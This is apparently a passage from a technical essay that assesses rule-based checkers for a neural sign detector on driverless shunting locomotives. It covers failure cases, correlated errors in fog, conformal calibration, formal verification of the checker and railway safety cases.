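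A quarter of a disc is longest in the direction from one end of its arc to the other, so the fitted lines run diagonally. The lines in the upper left and lower right quarters rise to the right at about 38 degrees, which is within the range for Sh1, the sign that cancels the order to stop. These two quarters have equal areas, equal angles and no points in common. If the shadow also makes the detector report Sh1, the checker accepts a stop sign as Sh1.

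Raising the lower size limit from 10% to 20% of the crop would prevent this, but it would also reject genuine signs whose disc is less than about 83% as wide as the crop. Requiring exactly one matching pair wouldn't help, because the other two quarters lean the opposite way.

### Look-alikes

Some wrong detections pass the check even though the program has measured everything correctly. Roßbach and Leuschel show a wrong detection that satisfies their whole definition of a stop sign, and the Ts3 sign for banking locomotives appears to satisfy the definition of Sh1. A sharper camera or a better contour algorithm would only make such objects pass more reliably.

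Tighter tolerances can remove imperfect look-alikes but not exact copies. A photograph of Sh1 on a poster has the right contours at the right angles. So does a real Sh1 for the neighbouring track, which may be the more important case in a shunting yard. In that case, the sign is detected correctly, and the mistake is applying it to this train.

To exclude these cases, the property must use information from outside the crop, such as a map that assigns each sign to a track, or a distance measurement to check the sign's physical size.

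### One fog, two failures

Multiplying the detector's error rate by the checker's gives the rate of accepted errors only if the two fail independently. In the contour check, both use the same image, so fog, a dirty lens or a low sun affects both at once, and an adversarial image can too.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Fog covers 2% of frames. The detector makes a false detection in 20% of those frames, compared with 0.6% in clear air, and the checker is also much worse at catching false detections in fog:

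| | Clear air | Fog | Average over all frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frames | 98% | 2% | |
| Frames with a false detection | 0.6% | 20% | 0.988% |
| Chance that the checker accepts a false detection | 0.05% | 10% | 0.249% |
| Accepted errors, as a share of all frames | 0.0003% | 0.0400% | 0.0403% total |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.988% × 0.249% = 0.0025%. The true figure is about 0.040%, about 16 times as high. At ten frames per second, the product implies roughly one accepted error an hour and the true figure roughly 15, although in practice the errors would occur in clusters. An engineer who tested only in clear air would expect 0.0003%, when the true figure is more than 130 times as high.

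In general, if $p$ is the detector's error rate under given conditions and $q$ is the checker's acceptance rate under the same conditions, then

$$E[pq] = E[p]\,E[q] + \mathrm{Cov}(p,q)$$

where $E$ is the average over all conditions. The covariance is positive when both rates rise together. In the example, it accounts for 94% of the accepted errors.

Over 99% of the accepted errors occur in fog, so improving the checker in clear air would prevent almost none of them. The engineer can still get the correct total from the averages by measuring the acceptance rate over all false detections instead of all frames. That rate is 4.1%, and 0.988% × 4.1% gives 0.040% again. But the test must then contain fog in the right proportion, which is hard to arrange for rare conditions.

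In bad weather, the main problem for real detectors may instead be missed objects. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) reports that precision fell by 20% and recall by 65% under the most severe simulated conditions. *DFR-TSD* (2020) also found that precision fell much less than recall for all four methods it compared, because the number of false detections hardly increased. In that study's heaviest simulated snow, a sign lost almost all its shape and colour. Both studies use older detectors, but if newer ones also mainly miss objects, a checker that rejects some of the remaining correct detections would make the problem worse.

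Blur can cause classification errors. *CURE-TSR* (2017) tested programs that classified signs in images already cropped to the sign, and severe blur reduced every method's performance by at least 27%. A blurred bar on a railway sign could similarly cause the detector to confuse Sh0 and Sh1, and the checker would have to measure the direction of the same blurred bar.

### A third verdict

The checker could return "inconclusive" when it has no reliable measurements. Currently, the contour check rejects a reported Sh1 both when it finds two clear halves with a level bar between them and when it finds nothing. The first result contradicts the detector, but finding nothing is not evidence for or against the detector's report.

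The checker could treat a condition as inconclusive if the sign is too small, the contrast is too low or the program finds no usable contours. A property made of several conditions is then false if any condition is false, true if all are true, and inconclusive otherwise.

The distinction is useful mainly for stop signs. In the simulated shunting yard, trains ran past stop signals when the checker wrongly rejected stop signs. With a third verdict, the controller could obey a stop report that the checker can't confirm and ignore one that the measurements contradict. For a report of "track free", the train has to wait in both cases, so the third verdict changes little.

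In the fog example, suppose the checker recognises 90% of the foggy frames and returns "inconclusive" for them. Accepted errors then fall from 0.040% to about 0.004% of frames, and 1.8% of all frames become inconclusive. This assumes that accepted errors are no more common in the unrecognised 10% than in the other foggy frames. If light fog causes detector errors without lowering the contrast enough to trigger the test, the benefit will be smaller.

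The image quality test should use the crop rather than the whole image. *CURE-TSR* laid patterns of dirt over entire images, and heavier dirt didn't always reduce performance because it often missed the sign. A test of the whole image would have returned "inconclusive" for many signs that were visible.

A third verdict of "inconclusive" doesn't help when a wrong measurement looks reliable. The quarters of the shadowed stop sign are large and have sharp edges, so the checker wouldn't mark them inconclusive.

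### Margins around the limits

Small measurement errors matter most near a limit. Instead of a plain yes or no, a checker can calculate how far a measurement is from violating the property, which temporal logic calls robustness. For the angle condition, with measured angle $\hat\sigma$ and expected angle $a$, this is

$$\hat\rho = 18^\circ - |\hat\sigma - a|$$

The condition is true if $\hat\rho$ is zero or more. If the measured angle can be wrong by up to $e$ degrees, the checker can accept only when $\hat\rho \ge e$, reject when $\hat\rho < -e$, and return "inconclusive" in between. With $e = 5$, it accepts deviations of up to 13 degrees and rejects those above 23. If the error never exceeds 5 degrees, every accepted sign satisfies the angle condition.

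Lost and merged contours cause jumps in the measurements that no reasonable margin can cover. When the bar of a stop sign disappears, the white area changes from two regions of about 29% of the crop to a single region of 79%. In the shadow example, the measured angle jumps from 0 to 38 degrees. A margin wide enough to cover such jumps would leave nothing to accept.

### A different sensor

A second sensor is the most direct response to common causes because it doesn't use the same pixels. Roßbach and Leuschel mention a proposal for trains that combines several sensors and relies on their perception methods being statistically independent. The fog example shows that designers would have to establish this independence for each condition, not just on average across all weather.

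If a radar check follows the contour check and accepts 5% of the remaining errors in any weather, accepted errors in the example fall from 0.040% to 0.002% of frames. A LiDAR check could plausibly accept 50% of the remaining errors in fog, in which case accepted errors would fall only to about 0.020% of frames.

The second sensor must also be able to measure the relevant feature. A radar might confirm that something is beside the track, which would expose some ghosts, but it would not distinguish Sh0 from Sh1, which differ by a painted bar. A LiDAR that records the strength of its reflections might detect the bar at short range. A second camera in another position would record the bar and would not be affected by dirt on the first lens or by many obstructions, but fog would affect both cameras.

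### Limits from calibration data

The margin $e$ in the angle example was a guess. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that derives such a margin from measured errors. The engineer runs the monitor on $n$ calibration drives for which the truth is known, gives each drive an error score and sorts the scores. The margin is the score in position

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The score of a new drive is then within the margin with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

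With 99 calibration drives and $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, $k$ is 90. If the new drive is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution and however the monitor works.

It requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new drive with any calibration drive would not change the statistics. Data from a dry summer are therefore of little use for winter. Artificial disturbances are also a doubtful substitute for real ones. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that a detector that handles synthetic Gaussian blur may still fail under motion blur or poor focus, although the images look similar.

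Even with suitable data, the guarantee holds only on average across drives. If 2% of drives are foggy and $\alpha$ is 10%, the monitor can fail on every foggy drive without breaking the guarantee. Calibrating separately for fog would fix this, but it requires enough foggy drives and a reliable way to recognise fog.

Low error rates also require a lot of data, since $k$ can't be larger than $n$. Nine drives are enough in principle for $\alpha = 10\%$, but a rate of one failure in 10,000 drives requires at least 9,999 calibration drives with known truth.

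### Properties based on example images

Another response is to replace hand-written features with learned ones. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that, without learned features, a condition such as "the gripper is holding the object" would need its own detector or a task-specific feature extractor, either of which can be brittle.

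Their method uses an encoder, a neural network that converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes should have embeddings that are close together. The engineer supplies one or more target images of the condition, and the condition counts as true if the current embedding $z_t$ is close enough to the embedding $z_g$ of one of them:

$$\min_{g}\, d(z_t, z_g) \le \varepsilon$$

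Temporal operators then combine these conditions over several frames. In one example, the target images show a gripper that hasn't grasped an object, and the threshold $\varepsilon$ is 0.409. The distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the formula "always not grasped" becomes false at the fourth frame, when the gripper closes on the object.

Kapoor and colleagues choose the threshold either by maximising the F1 score on calibration data or by using conformal prediction. In the conformal version, each calibration run's score is the largest distance among the frames where the condition is actually true. The monitor then recognises all such frames in a new run with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

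This guarantee limits missed events, which is right for a condition such as "too close to the obstacle" but would be wrong for checking permission signals. If the condition is "this is Sh1", the guarantee limits how often the checker rejects a real Sh1 but not how often it accepts a stop sign. An engineer could limit false acceptances instead by calibrating on the smallest distances in images that don't show Sh1.

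The researchers compared the monitor with the true state in three kinds of test:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulated car reaching a goal, F1 threshold | Precision 0.87, recall 0.83 |
| The same, conformal threshold with $\alpha$ = 10% | Precision 0.79, recall 0.93 |
| Three simulated robot-arm tasks, F1 threshold | Average F1 of 0.82, against 0.79 and 0.75 for two other embedding methods |
| Five recorded tasks with real robot arms | Average F1 of 0.81, against 0.39 for a vision-language model |

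The results vary a good deal between tasks. F1 was only 0.59 on one simulated robot task. On the recorded task with four phases, the vision-language model did slightly better. That model was small and dated from 2024, so the large average difference is weak evidence of how newer models would compare.

In a further test, Kapoor and colleagues ran the monitor on 15 recordings of a robot grasping an object and then releasing it. The monitor detected every frame after the release, but its precision was only 0.16. It classified only 16% of frames correctly, which suggests that it reported a release in nearly every frame. They explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just released it.

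They add that the monitor still identified the order "grasp, then release" in all the recordings. This is weak evidence, because a condition that is almost always true will also be true after the grasp. All the recordings contained the correct order, so the test couldn't show whether the monitor would reject a wrong one.

The method adds three parts that users have to trust: the encoder, the choice of target images and the threshold. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people can't yet fully interpret the conditions and that the encoder must separate the relevant states. Sh0 and Sh1 would be hard to separate because they look so alike. The encoder and the perception network both process the camera's pixels, so fog can still cause both to fail.

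### Predicting physical quantities with a guaranteed margin

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* keeps conditions an engineer can understand, such as one on the distance to the nearest obstacle. A neural network predicts the robustness of each condition from the last four images. The monitor then evaluates the formula with simple arithmetic. "Always" takes the minimum over the period, "eventually" the maximum, "and" the smaller of two values, and "or" the larger.

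The monitor subtracts a margin $q$, obtained by conformal prediction, from the predicted robustness to get a lower limit. The verdict is "safe" if this limit is zero or more, and "uncertain" otherwise. The monitor has no "unsafe" verdict because a negative lower limit doesn't prove a violation.

Researchers tested two versions of the monitor. A "rolling" monitor predicts the current value of each condition and combines the values over time. A "semantic" monitor directly predicts the minimum or maximum over each period, which is harder to learn but avoids accumulating errors across frames. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, both versions needed similar margins for periods of four steps. For 16 steps, the semantic monitor needed a margin of 0.56 and the rolling monitor needed 2.25.

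They also used recorded traffic from Waymo. This table shows the semantic monitor's results for conditions that must hold throughout a period of 0.4 seconds. The paper offers a guarantee of 90% either for a randomly chosen moment or for a whole drive at once:

| Condition | Really safe | Certified safe (random moment) | Unsafe moments certified as safe | Certified safe (whole drive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
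| Clear space ahead | 100% | 96.9% | none to certify | 64.1% |
| $p_s$ | 96% | 85.0% | 31.9% | 52.0% |
| $p_\tau$ | 62% | 32.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| $p_h$ | 40% | 21.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% |

The paper classes the last three as safety-critical conditions. For $p_s$, the monitor certified almost a third of the unsafe moments as safe, yet it met its guarantee. The guarantee allows the lower limit to be too high at 10% of moments, and only 4% of moments were unsafe, so the monitor could have certified every unsafe moment as safe and still met it. A 90% guarantee can therefore provide much less safety than it seems to when unsafe moments are rare.

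The guarantee for whole drives is stronger, and under it the monitor certified no unsafe moments as safe in this test. But it also certified far fewer safe moments. For $p_\tau$, 62% of moments were safe and the monitor confirmed only 4.3%, so a car that needed this confirmation to keep moving would be stopped most of the time.

The researchers drew the Waymo images from recorded positions, as 64-by-64-pixel views from above, instead of using camera pictures, so the images contain no dirt, glare or motion blur. The simulated crossing included fog, noise and compression, but the 90% guarantee applies to new images only if they contain such disturbances about as often as the calibration images. The paper refers to other conformal methods for handling changes in conditions but doesn't test them.

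The arithmetic that evaluates the formulas is simple enough to verify, but the predicted distances come from a neural network, and the only evidence for their accuracy is the calibration data. Using either learned method as the checker would put a neural network back into the trusted base, along with the data that set its thresholds.

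## What can be proved about the checker and the system around it

The contour check consists of a few comparisons and some calls to an image library. It contains no neural network, so proving properties of its code is a realistic goal. To support a claim that a train is safe, such a proof must be combined with a proof about the steering software and evidence about the images.

### The correctness requirement

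Roßbach and Leuschel require only that their checker correctly decide whether an image meets the definition of a class, and they call this requirement REQ. For the shunting signs, the definition is the six conditions on pairs of contours. Roßbach and Leuschel assume that the contour detection algorithm is correctly implemented.

Let $C$ be the contours with their measured areas and angles, $V_k(C)$ the program's verdict for class $k$, and $\varphi_k(C)$ the formula for that class. Under this assumption, the requirement becomes

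$$\forall C:\ V_k(C) = \text{accept} \iff \varphi_k(C)$$

Roßbach and Leuschel suggest proving that the code matches the formula with a solver such as Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. The engineer uses the solver to search for measurements on which the code and the formula disagree. If the solver proves there are none, the two agree on every possible measurement, which testing could not show.

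Condition 6, for example, requires each angle to be within 18 degrees of the expected angle $a$. If the programmer forgot the absolute value and wrote $\sigma - a \le 18$, the solver could return $\sigma = 0$ and $a = 45$ as a counterexample. The faulty code computes −45, which is less than 18, so a level stop sign would pass this condition for Sh1, the sign that lifts the stop. After the programmer corrects the line, the solver finds no counterexample.

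A less obvious mistake can occur in conditions 1 and 2, which limit how much the second contour's area and angle may differ from the first's. A programmer might reasonably ignore the order of the contours and require the smaller area to be at least 80% of the larger, and likewise for the angles. This program would accept one contour of 10,000 square pixels at 40 degrees and another of 8,000 at 50 degrees. The formula rejects them in either order:

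| First contour | Condition 1 (areas) | Condition 2 (angles) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at 40° | 8,000 ≤ 8,000 ≤ 12,000: pass | 32 ≤ 50 ≤ 48: fail |
| 8,000 at 50° | 6,400 ≤ 10,000 ≤ 9,600: fail | 40 ≤ 40 ≤ 60: pass |

Each condition holds in one order, but the formula requires both to hold in the same order. A solver would find this disagreement, which a tester could easily miss. The programmer's version is arguably the better definition, so perhaps the formula should be changed.

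These proofs treat areas and angles as given numbers, so they don't cover how the OpenCV library resized the image, found the contours, calculated their areas or fitted the lines. If the library measured a level bar at 40 degrees, the proof would still be valid and the checker could accept a stop sign as Sh1. Roßbach and Leuschel call the library's algorithms "proven-in-use" but not formally verified. Wide use is weaker evidence than a proof because users soon notice a crash but may never notice a contour missing from an unusual image.

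### Whether the proof is trivial

In 2023, Roßbach and Leuschel stated the requirement and left its verification to future work. In their 2025 article, they write that such a proof can "trivially be obtained in any serious production environment". They claim in one section to provide the verification, but in the next they describe the prototype as not yet verified. The article contains no proof, so the prototype is unverified.

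The claim is fair for the comparisons because, with fixed tolerances, they are linear inequalities, which solvers handle routinely. The rest of the program needs more work.

The number of contours varies from image to image, so the proof must also cover the loop over pairs of contours. The usual method is to show that, after any number of iterations, the program has accepted if and only if one of the pairs examined so far satisfies the formula. If the prototype stops at the first pair of similar contours, even when their angles don't fit the class, it violates this requirement.

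Rounding can also make a value exactly on a limit fail the check, because Python calculates 1.2 × 3 as slightly less than 3.6. The proof has to model this rounding or allow a small margin. Python checks data types only while the program runs, and Roßbach and Leuschel plan a version in a type-safe language.

Finally, the prototype almost certainly fails the requirement as printed, because of the mismatched units in conditions 3 and 4. A solver would detect the discrepancy between the code and the formula, but an engineer would have to decide which is wrong. All of this is routine for such a small program, though "trivial" understates the work.

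### Languages for writing monitors

Code is easier to review if it looks like the property it checks. In *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues recommend languages in which engineers write only the property and a tool generates the program. Their example is a rule that after an aircraft is commanded to climb, its altitude must increase over three readings within one second. The rule takes six lines in RTLola, including comments, while a handwritten version in pseudocode takes 41 and needs a separate timer process.

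The handwritten version also contains an error that the paper doesn't mention. The program overwrites its record of success at every reading, so it wrongly reports a violation if the aircraft climbs for three readings and then levels off before the timer ends. The RTLola version avoids this by canceling the timer as soon as the aircraft has climbed for three readings.

RTLola can also calculate memory limits before the program runs and generate code with annotations that let a verification tool confirm that the code matches the specification. For a sign checker, this could replace much of the manual proof. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that most of these tools are academic and that no single language covers every kind of property. If the specification contained a wrong condition, such as a comparison of an area with a length, the generated code would contain it too.

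### How the steering proof depends on perception

The KI-LOK researchers modelled the steering software in B, a formal language that describes a system by its state and the operations that change that state under stated conditions. They didn't model the neural network because, according to Leuschel and colleagues, the correctness of obstacle detection can't be described mathematically. The model uses only the network's output.

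A simplified example shows what a proof about steering can achieve. Let $p$ be the train's position, $s$ the position of the next stop sign and $\hat{s}$ the position recorded by the software. The software may move the train forward by one unit only if

$$p + 1 < \hat{s}$$

If the train starts before $\hat{s}$, it stays before $\hat{s}$ after every permitted move. This completes the proof about $\hat{s}$, but safety depends on the real position $s$. Safety follows only if we also assume $\hat{s} \le s$, meaning that the software never places the stop sign farther away than it is. If the detector reports the stop sign as Sh1, the software records no stop sign and permits every move, and the train passes the real sign without breaking the proved rule.

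The project's main formula has the same structure. In shortened form, it is

$$\Box\big(\text{moving} \Rightarrow Y(\text{decision} \wedge \text{signals} \wedge \text{points} \wedge \text{obstacles} \wedge \text{track})\big) \Rightarrow \Box\,\text{safe}$$

$Y$ means "in the previous step". "Decision" means that the steering software decided to move, and the other four terms mean that the train correctly recognised all signals, points (track switches), obstacles and the course of the track. If any of these terms is false before a move, the left side is false, so the formula is true for that run even if the train crashes.

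Leuschel and colleagues verified the formula only for reduced versions of the model, such as one with known signal positions. They used model checking, which searches every state the system can reach, and the full model had too many states to search.

The checker supports only part of the assumption about perception:

| Assumption | Support from a checker |
|---|---|
| Signals | Rejects most false reports of three signs, but can't find missed signs and creates new misses |
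| Course of the track | A separate prototype measures the angle of the curve to find errors in its predicted direction |
| Points | None |
| Obstacles | None |

The prototype for the track isolates the rails under the locomotive in the network's output and calculates their curve. Leuschel and colleagues give no error rates for it. They think the contour method is unpromising for other signs and objects.

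Even for the three signs, a verified checker would guarantee only that an accepted detection meets the six conditions, while the steering proof requires the sign to be real. Only tests can provide evidence that a detection meeting the conditions corresponds to a real sign.

### Running the model with the real detector

The project's earlier simulations used hand-chosen probabilities for perception errors. In 2024, Gruteser and colleagues replaced them with the real detector and the real checker. Their demonstrator runs the B model in ProB, a tool for executing and analysing such models. Each simulation step works as follows:

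1. The program randomly selects a video image that matches the train's position and the state of the signals. A signal becomes visible when the train is less than 10 distance units away.
2. The YOLOv8 detector processes the image. If it finds no signal, the program reports nothing to the model.
3. In runs with the checker, the program discards any detection that the checker rejects.
4. The program compares the remaining detection with the true state and triggers one of three events in the model: correct signal, wrong stop signal or wrong permission signal. Since the detector doesn't measure distance, the model places every detection at a fixed distance ahead of the train.
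5. The steering software recalculates how far the train may travel.
6. With a probability of 25%, something in the yard changes, such as a signal or a derailer. Otherwise, the train moves forward.

The model also contains a safety shield, a set of rules that disable unsafe operations, such as passing a detected stop signal. The shield includes the map rule, which stops the train when the detector misses an expected signal. The design uses the checker to guard against false detections.

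To identify dangerous situations in each of the 500 runs per setting, the researchers used five safety properties, SAF1 to SAF5, which the article doesn't define.

Neither figure is close to acceptable. The project had earlier set a provisional target of a 99.9% probability of a safe drive. Showing with 95% confidence that a setting meets this target would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, six times as many as the researchers ran for each setting.

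The demonstrator exposed a weakness that separate tests of the parts could miss. A signal can change to stop and the checker can then reject the new detection. ProB records each run, so the researchers could find this sequence by replaying the dangerous runs.

The percentages don't predict the safety of a real yard. The simulated yard changes on average once for every three train movements, which may make the dangerous sequence much more common than in practice. The random choice of images could have the opposite effect. If the checker rejects a stop sign because of dirt, the next simulated image may show a cleaner view, but a real train would keep approaching the same dirty sign.

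A realistic simulator would solve the second problem. Gruteser and colleagues had some success with a commercial train simulator, but it wasn't designed for a model that moves in discrete steps, and every run would have needed a new copy of the program.

### Timing and braking

Roßbach and Leuschel report that one check takes about 0.7 milliseconds on a desktop processor, compared with 2 milliseconds for the smallest detector and 8 for the medium one. The checker runs once for each detection, so checking an image with four detected signs takes about 2.8 milliseconds, longer than the smallest detector takes.

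The medium detector and four checks together take 10.8 milliseconds, which is still negligible for braking. A locomotive at 25 km/h travels 7.5 centimetres in that time, and needs about 48 metres to stop if it brakes at 0.5 m/s².

Wrong rejections cause much longer delays. If the camera takes ten images per second and the checker wrongly rejects a stop sign in ten successive images, the locomotive travels another 6.9 metres before it can respond. Making the checker faster would hardly shorten this delay, but obeying unconfirmed stop signs would remove it.

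A safety assessment also needs the longest time the check can take, and Roßbach and Leuschel give only an approximate figure. An engineer should be able to establish a maximum, because every crop has 206 by 206 pixels, which limits the amount of work. The engineer would have to test this on the train's own computer, because an ordinary desktop system can interrupt a program at any moment.

### Hazard rates and the safety case

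Roßbach and Leuschel start from the requirement that the automated system in a driverless train perform better than a human driver. Each function therefore has a tolerable hazard rate, an upper limit on how often it may fail dangerously. They write that neural networks are typically not accurate enough to meet this limit, but they don't give a number.

An invented limit of one dangerous error in 10 million hours shows the scale of the problem. Suppose a locomotive meets ten stop signs an hour, the detector reports 1% of them as permission to move, and the checker accepts a share $q$ of these errors. Then

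$$10 \times 0.01 \times q \le 10^{-7} \quad\text{gives}\quad q \le 10^{-6}$$

The checker is allowed to accept at most one in a million false detections. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take about 3 million independent false detections, and the checker would have to reject them all. The two published tests contained fewer than 45,000, and those weren't independent.

Combining several systems can reduce the amount of testing. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) analyses a design for slow driverless freight trains in which a voter combines the results of three independent modules, each with two channels. It concludes that the hazard rate becomes acceptable for specific applications under "certain not unreasonable assumptions".

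As in the fog example, shared causes can account for most of the cases where every module misses the same obstacle. If three modules each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and 1% of each module's misses have a cause that affects all three, they all miss the same obstacle about 10,000 times as often as independent modules would.

Railway standards offer little guidance on the neural network itself. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports that EN 50126, the European standard for railway safety processes, doesn't yet address machine learning. EN 50716, the 2023 standard for railway software, describes the challenges only abstractly, in an annex. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) describes how to build a safety argument for AI but doesn't specify the safety requirements the AI must meet. A contour checker, by contrast, is ordinary software, so engineers can apply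 existing methods to its code.

The UL 4600 standard for autonomous products is based on a safety case, which is a structured argument that connects each safety claim to evidence. Roßbach and Leuschel hope to contribute to such a case, but they consider full certification currently infeasible. Besides a proof of REQ, the safety case would need evidence about the conditions, the image library, the camera and the train's response to a rejection.

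Zeller and Schnitzer of Siemens describe a safety case for an obstacle detector on a driverless regional train, developed in the German project safe.trAIn. The project listed 22 concerns about AI and looked for methods to address each. It couldn't show that it had resolved four of them: the difference between synthetic and real data, unreliable behaviour in rare situations, uncertainty, and changes in the data during operation.

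The first of these applies directly to the contour checker, because Roßbach and Leuschel tested it on signs pasted into videos. KI-LOK's own method for a safety case combines a description of the operating conditions, generated tests, evaluation and run-time monitoring. Leuschel and colleagues write that it can estimate how often errors will occur in real use, provided the test data are representative. Zeller and Schnitzer question whether the resulting safety case is complete, although they acknowledge that lists of concerns like theirs may be incomplete too.

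The checker could give operators limited help in noticing changes during operation. If it suddenly rejects a larger share of detections, the cause might be a dirty lens, a new style of sign or a fault in the detector. The rejection rate alone wouldn't identify the cause, but it would give the operator a reason to inspect the system.
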